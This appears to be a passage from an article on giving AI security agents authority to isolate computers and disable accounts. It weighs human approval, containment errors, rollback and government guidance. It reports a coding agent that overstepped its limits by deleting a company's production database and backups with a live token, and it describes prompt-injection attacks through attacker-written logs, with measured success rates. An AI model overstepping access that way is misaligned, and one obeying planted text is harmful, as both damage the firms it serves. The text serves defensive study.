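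The harm of waiting is the hardest number to estimate, partly because it depends on how quickly attackers move from the first computer to others. Palo Alto Networks' *Precision Privilege Containment in the Era of High-Velocity Adversaries* gives an average of under 30 minutes, while UnderDefense gives a median of 48 minutes and a fastest case of 51 seconds. Both companies sell faster response. Going by either the average or the median, a 24-minute wait would often end before the attacker spread, but in the fastest case almost any approval would come too late.

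The rule makes several assumptions that a team should check:

- The chance p comes from past results. An agent's confidence score of 94% doesn't mean that 94% of such alerts are real, so the team has to check how many were.
- The action stops the attack. Isolating the clerk's laptop wouldn't stop an attacker using her session elsewhere, so D is close to zero and the agent shouldn't do it, however confident it is.
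- Each case stands alone. With a threshold of 4%, the firm could isolate 24 innocent laptops for every attacked one. Employees might lose patience well before that, and isolating 24 laptops at once could cost more than 24 times as much as isolating one.
- The firm cares only about average costs. A small firm that couldn't survive a long shutdown should give that outcome extra weight.
- The person who approves the action is always right.

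The last assumption is the weakest, and it is central to the dispute about approvals.

### Should a person approve every action?

Slankamenac, the architect at Dariel, argues that requiring a person to approve every step usually makes the response slow again and loses the benefit of automating it. He would let an agent isolate a single computer with little or no approval, but give it less authority over actions that are harder to reverse or affect more systems. He told IT-Online that he would rather people used their judgement to set policy and approve "the decisions that carry real weight".

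He also says a company's leaders should decide where an agent may act immediately, accepting that "maybe one or two percent" of those actions will be wrong and someone will have to reverse them by hand. For a laptop, that is a small burden. But a 2% limit is much stricter than 98% accuracy, because it applies to the share of containments that are wrong. In the 1,000-alert example, an agent could meet it only by wrongly flagging no more than about one harmless event in 2,450.

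A single percentage also does not account for the target. If an agent wrongly isolates two laptops out of 100, two people lose some working time, but wrongly isolating a domain controller twice could stop the whole firm both times. Slankamenac's own principle of automating according to consequence suggests a separate limit for each type of action.

UnderDefense would require a person to approve every isolation and account suspension, because it believes a team can't cleanly reverse these actions. Without that approval, an agent's error takes effect immediately. The company argues that a wrong containment, such as shutting down a working production system, leaves the team with two incidents instead of one. It advises teams to treat an action as high-risk whenever they are unsure.

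But UnderDefense also warns that approvals must be rare, because an attacker could flood analysts with requests until a tired analyst accepts a malicious one. The ASD guide that recommends human approval also lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI. Requiring approval for every containment makes it hard to keep approvals rare. At the rate in the 1,000-alert example, a SOC with 4,484 alerts a day would receive about 176 approval requests a day, or about one every eight minutes.

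Approval is worth the delay only if the analyst catches enough mistakes. Suppose a tired analyst rejects only half of the wrong requests. For the domain controller at p = 50%, the approval step then prevents an average of $25,000 in losses from wrongful isolation instead of $50,000, but the delay still costs $40,000, so the firm would be better off without the approval step. If the analyst accepts every request, approval prevents no mistakes and the firm still bears the cost of the delay.

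Speeding up approval may be better than removing it. If an on-call responder answered within five minutes and the harm grew steadily, the average cost of waiting would fall from $40,000 to about $8,300. Approval would then be worthwhile even if the responder caught only half the mistakes. A firm could provide this response time for its few critical servers if it stopped asking people to approve actions on every laptop.

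A more accurate agent may also make analysts' approval less reliable, because an analyst who has accepted the last 200 requests may stop reading them. A team can check for this by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong request aimed at a test account and counting how often analysts approve such requests.

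## What goes wrong when an agent can contain, and how is the damage undone?

Even a team with a good policy and attentive approvers will sometimes contain the wrong thing. The agent may mistake harmless activity for an attack, or recognise a real attack and respond too broadly. It may have authority that nobody meant to give it, or an attacker may have written some of the text it relied on. Researchers have measured some of these mistakes in simulations, but reports from real SOCs are scarce.

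### Isolating a legitimate system

Many ordinary activities look like attacks in a log. *PocketAgents* (2026), a research design for narrowly limited defence agents, gives the example of a large data transfer, which may be theft on one computer and a scheduled backup on another. An agent that doesn't know about the backup could isolate the server partway through it.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon agent on 794 simulated cloud incidents based on Amazon's own response records. The agent recognised 97.1% of the 475 attacks, but it also judged 85 of the 319 harmless cases, or about 27%, to be malicious. It misjudged more than half of the harmless cases involving suspicious files.

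Begimher and colleagues penalize a missed attack much more heavily than a false alarm in their overall score because, they reason, a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. That is reasonable for triage, but a false alarm does more harm when the agent can act on its verdict by isolating a computer. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts with 20 real attacks, this agent would contain about 19 attackers and 261 innocent targets, so 93% of its containments would be wrong. It might do better on a real SOC's alerts, since the researchers designed the harmless cases to resemble attacks.

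Human approval might not solve this. The same paper estimates that experienced analysts working under time pressure wrongly flag 20% to 30% of harmless alerts. An approver needs either more time than those analysts had or information the agent lacked.

*PocketAgents* would supply some of that information in advance, in a file that lists trusted networks, each computer's role and the services it should run. The file could prevent the backup mistake if somebody keeps it up to date.

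Another safeguard is a second opinion, but its value depends on who gives it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an agent's investigation on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario. The agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, often because they closed an alert when a search found nothing. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors.

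Tsegai and colleagues then had one agent challenge the decision separately and another weigh both sides. This cut missed attacks to 3.1%, and by the paper's figures only about 12 of roughly 230 escalated alerts were harmless. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts. A one-line program that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of attacks, with no false alarms. The design may work well, but this test can't show how it would perform when attacks and harmless events trigger the same rules.

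### Responding too broadly to a real attack

An agent can correctly identify an attack and still do unnecessary damage. Suppose it concludes that someone has stolen the accounts clerk's session, then isolates the payroll server because she used it that afternoon. The attacker still has access to her mailbox, and everyone at the firm is paid late.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested for this directly. Four models each played 40 episodes in which they investigated simulated attacks and could isolate computers, block internet domains and reset users' accounts while the attacker continued to advance. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often also contained innocent targets. The last column of the table below is derived from the other two.

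| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Share of the episodes with containment that included a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Sonnet 4.5 looks much safer than GPT-5.2 in the middle columns mostly because it acted less often. When it did contain something, it was nearly as likely as GPT-5.2 to make a mistake. Three of the four models made most of their containments before checking any trusted evidence about the target.

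These rates don't apply to commercial products. Barnes published the results alone, used few episodes and had no human analysts for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Still, the test is more relevant to containment than a triage score because Barnes counted the actions the models executed, regardless of what they wrote in their reports.

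A response can also be too weak. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, gave a small open model, Phi-4, 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. It proposed 41 actions, which all needed approval, and none ran. The 36 proposals for a password-guessing attack were right. Four times, the model proposed blocking the attacker's address in response to an attack through a stolen account, when it should have proposed disabling the account. In the last proposal, it chose the right action, stopping a malicious program, but took the target from the wrong field of the alert.

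The model could choose only from a short list of permitted actions, and ordinary software checked each target's format. That check would have rejected the malformed target but accepted the address blocks, since blocking an address is on the list, and the attacker could have continued from another address. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a failure their design contained, but the design only kept the agent from doing something more dangerous.

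An older study, *IRCopilot* (2025), also found that choosing the response was harder than carrying it out. It attributes 74 of the models' failures to a wrong response strategy and 30 to wrong commands.

Some researchers want agents to weigh the consequences of containment explicitly. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes that an agent justify each containment in terms of data security, availability and business continuity, and predict what would happen if nobody acted. *AgentSOC* ranks possible responses partly by company policy and business impact. An approver can check a written justification, but a model can write a convincing one for a bad decision.

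*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a safeguard that depends less on the agent's reasoning. It would first try each action on a simulated copy of the network to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server, which other computers need to find each other. However, the copy can reveal only the dependencies someone has built into it, so it might include the DNS server but not the fact that the clerk runs payroll on Thursdays.

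### Authority that grows after approval

An agent can gain authority without anyone deciding to grant it. Suppose the manufacturing firm approves an agent to disable employees' accounts and adds its identity to the senior analysts' group, which has that permission. Six months later, the IT department lets the group isolate servers so that a new analyst can do her job. The agent can now isolate servers too, although its recorded approval covers only disabling accounts.

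The May 2026 guidance from ASD and its partner agencies warns about this kind of inherited permission. It also describes a "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own extensive permissions to do something for a person who lacks them. For example, a trainee who can't isolate servers might ask an agent that can. A third problem is that an agent may keep using a permission after an administrator has removed it, if software checks the agent's permissions only at startup.

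The guidance illustrates these problems with invented scenarios, but there is a real example from outside security operations. The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, said a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*. The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it with a token that also worked on live systems. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data and now holds such deletions for 48 hours so customers can undo them.

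ASD and its partners recommend checking an agent's authority at every request and issuing credentials for powerful actions only when the agent needs them. Microsoft's dynamic permissions follow the same idea. A firm can also test for unwanted authority each month by using the agent's identity to attempt a forbidden action on a test server. If the action succeeds, somebody has widened the agent's permissions.

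### Text written by an attacker

To investigate an attack, an agent has to read logs, emails and files, some of which the attacker may have written. A language model receives its instructions and its evidence as text, so it may treat part of the evidence as an instruction or rely on false information. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. It might lead an agent to dismiss a real attack or to contain a harmless target, in which case the firm's own security software causes an outage.

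Barnes also measured this by counting how often a model acted on details that appeared only in planted text. Crude attempts worked 0% to 7% of the time, depending on the model, while text that fitted the situation worked 15% to 25% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 contained the fewest innocent targets but still acted on text that fitted the situation 20% of the time, so a firm can't assume that a cautious agent is hard to manipulate.

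Koutidis and colleagues tested a filter that screens text before the agent reads it. Their model alone recognised 25% of 200 hostile inputs, while the system with the filter caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. Eleven hostile inputs still got through, and an attacker may need only one. The hostile inputs were general harmful requests adapted to look like log entries, so the test is weak evidence of how the filter would handle text written specifically to redirect containment.

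Filters miss some attempts, so an agent also needs limits on what it can do once an attacker has misled it. A short list of permitted actions keeps planted text from giving the agent new powers. *PocketAgents* also requires that the target appear in the incident's records, which would stop an agent from acting on an unrelated computer. But an attacker who can write log entries may be able to put a real server's name in those records. The firm should therefore also check targets against a list the attacker can't edit, and mark on that list the servers an agent may never isolate on its own.

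### Confirmed cases in production

None of the vendors or customers quoted above describes a confirmed case in which a language-model security agent wrongly contained something in production. The closest is Yovanovich's test, in which an agent recommended blocking a program that every Windows computer uses, but no workflow acted on it. The PocketOS deletion was real, but that agent had no security role.

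This is weak evidence that the agents are safe, and cases may be public elsewhere. A firm that locks out its own payroll clerk for an hour and the vendor that supplied the agent both have little reason to announce it. The help desk might record the problem as a failed sign-in. If a playbook disabled the account, the log may show the playbook but not the agent whose verdict triggered it.

Agents with authority to contain threats are new. Without published counts of their containments, a lack of reported mistakes could mean that they are rarely wrong or that they rarely act.

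### Reversing a containment

Before reversing a containment action, a responder should make sure the agent won't repeat it. The evidence that misled the agent is probably still in the logs, so the agent could contain the same target again minutes later. An interruption control like Charlotte AI's can stop the current run, but another alert could start a new one. The responder may also need to exempt the target from containment until someone has corrected the cause of the mistake.

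| Action | How to reverse it | What reversal doesn't restore | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Release it from the EDR console | Interrupted file transfers and remote sessions, including those of any virtual machines on it | Whether an attacker has left a way back in |
| Disable an account | Re-enable it in every directory that controls it | Missed deadlines and approvals | Whether the password and second factor are still under the employee's control |
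| Revoke sessions | Nobody can restore them, so the user signs in again | Unsaved work, and automated jobs that relied on the old sign-in | Whether the person signing in is the employee |
| Block an address | Remove the block from every product that received it | Orders, payments and messages that failed in the meantime | Who else uses the address |

Isolating a computer leaves its connection to the security service open, so the release command can reach the computer as long as it is switched on. Network access returns quickly, but a database or factory program that lost its connection may need a restart. The larger risk is that the responder takes a correct containment for a mistake and releases a computer that an attacker still controls.

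A computer may still be compromised after an agent says it is clean. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of 10 compromised cloud servers and asked for a report on each attack and a plan to repair the damage. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model produced a complete report and repair plan for any server. The models averaged 75.4% for detecting malicious files and other direct signs of the intrusion, but only 58.8% for detecting the mechanisms that let an attacker return. The test covered written reports, which other language models graded, so the scores are approximate.

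If the agent wrongly disables the clerk's account at 18:36 and the analyst re-enables it at 19:00, Exchange Online's delay could keep the clerk out of her email until 19:40. If the agent also reset her password, she needs a new one and may need help from someone who can confirm her identity.

After an agent revokes sessions, restoring access is easy for a person, who can sign in again, but harder for software. A nightly report that runs under a clerk's sign-in may fail until she signs in again, and nobody may notice until morning. Before a team lets an agent revoke sessions, it should find such jobs and move them to accounts of their own.

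An agent may have sent the same block to the firewall, the EDR software and the email filter. If a responder removes it from only one of them, a confusing partial fault can remain, such as a supplier's website working while its invoices don't arrive. The responder needs a list of every place that received the block.

*SENTINEL-RL* would require the agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes and attach the script to the incident ticket, so that an analyst could run it with one click. When acting alone, the agent could take only actions that the design labels reversible. These include ending a live session, although no script can bring the session back. A script should also restore the earlier state, which isn't always the normal one. If an administrator had already restricted the clerk's account for another reason, a script that just enabled it would give her more access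 than she had before the agent acted.

### Reconstructing the decision

After restoring access, the team needs to find out why the agent acted. A record of the action alone won't explain it. A useful log would contain:

- the alert that started the run and the rule that raised it
- each search the agent made, when it made it, and what came back, including empty results
- the original text of the emails, files and log entries it read
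- the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools
- the verdict, the confidence score and the agent's written reasons
- the exact action, target and settings, and the target's state beforehand
- the identity and permissions behind the action
- who approved it, when, and what evidence they saw
- the security product's response and any later reversal

Suppose the agent locked out the clerk because she appeared to be in another country, but she was using the company VPN. The team might find in the log that the agent searched for VPN use and got no results because those records arrived ten minutes late. The firm should then make the agent wait for the records. If the log did not include the empty search, the team might rewrite the agent's instructions instead and see the same mistake the following week.

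Koutidis and colleagues keep every command, the model's reasons and the result in one record for each incident. Tsegai and colleagues use a ledger where agents can add entries but can't change earlier ones. This restriction matters if an attacker may have influenced the agent, because the agent could otherwise alter the evidence of its own mistake.

Even a complete log may not show why the agent acted, because the same model generates the written reasons, and they may not match what determined its choice. Running the agent again won't confirm those reasons either, since ASD and its partners note that an agent can act differently on an identical prompt. The agent's searches and the original evidence are therefore more useful than its explanation.

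### The joint government guidance of May 2026

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance it wrote with ASD, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance covers agents of every kind, and the agencies are more cautious than most vendors. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Taken literally, this would rule out letting an agent isolate a domain controller, and perhaps letting it disable accounts at all. But the guidance also explains how people should approve high-impact actions, which suggests the agencies expect some organisations to go further.

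The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs that record their work. The agencies also want a register of approved agents, so that systems can refuse any agent that isn't on it.

The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. High-impact actions need a person's approval beforehand, and people should be able to watch and interrupt an agent while it works. For actions with moderate stakes, the guidance suggests approval by several agents. The results from Tsegai and colleagues support this only if the reviewing agent works separately from the first. Even then, two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake.

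Under the guidance, an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. During an attack, this leaves the attacker in place until someone responds, which is the harm from waiting in the earlier decision rule, though stopping is the safe choice in most jobs. A firm that follows this advice needs someone available to take over.

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and being able to audit and reverse them. They also recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent so that a team can return to one that behaved well. The guidance gives no procedures for reversing particular containment actions, so a firm has to write and rehearse its own.

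The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also published a shorter version. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, it asks organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported that in August the NCSC again called for oversight and tight access controls, and also for sandboxing, which confines an agent to a restricted environment. The manufacturing firm would have trouble naming someone who can stop the agent, because if it starts locking out the wrong people at 18:36, the only analyst on shift is busy until 19:00.
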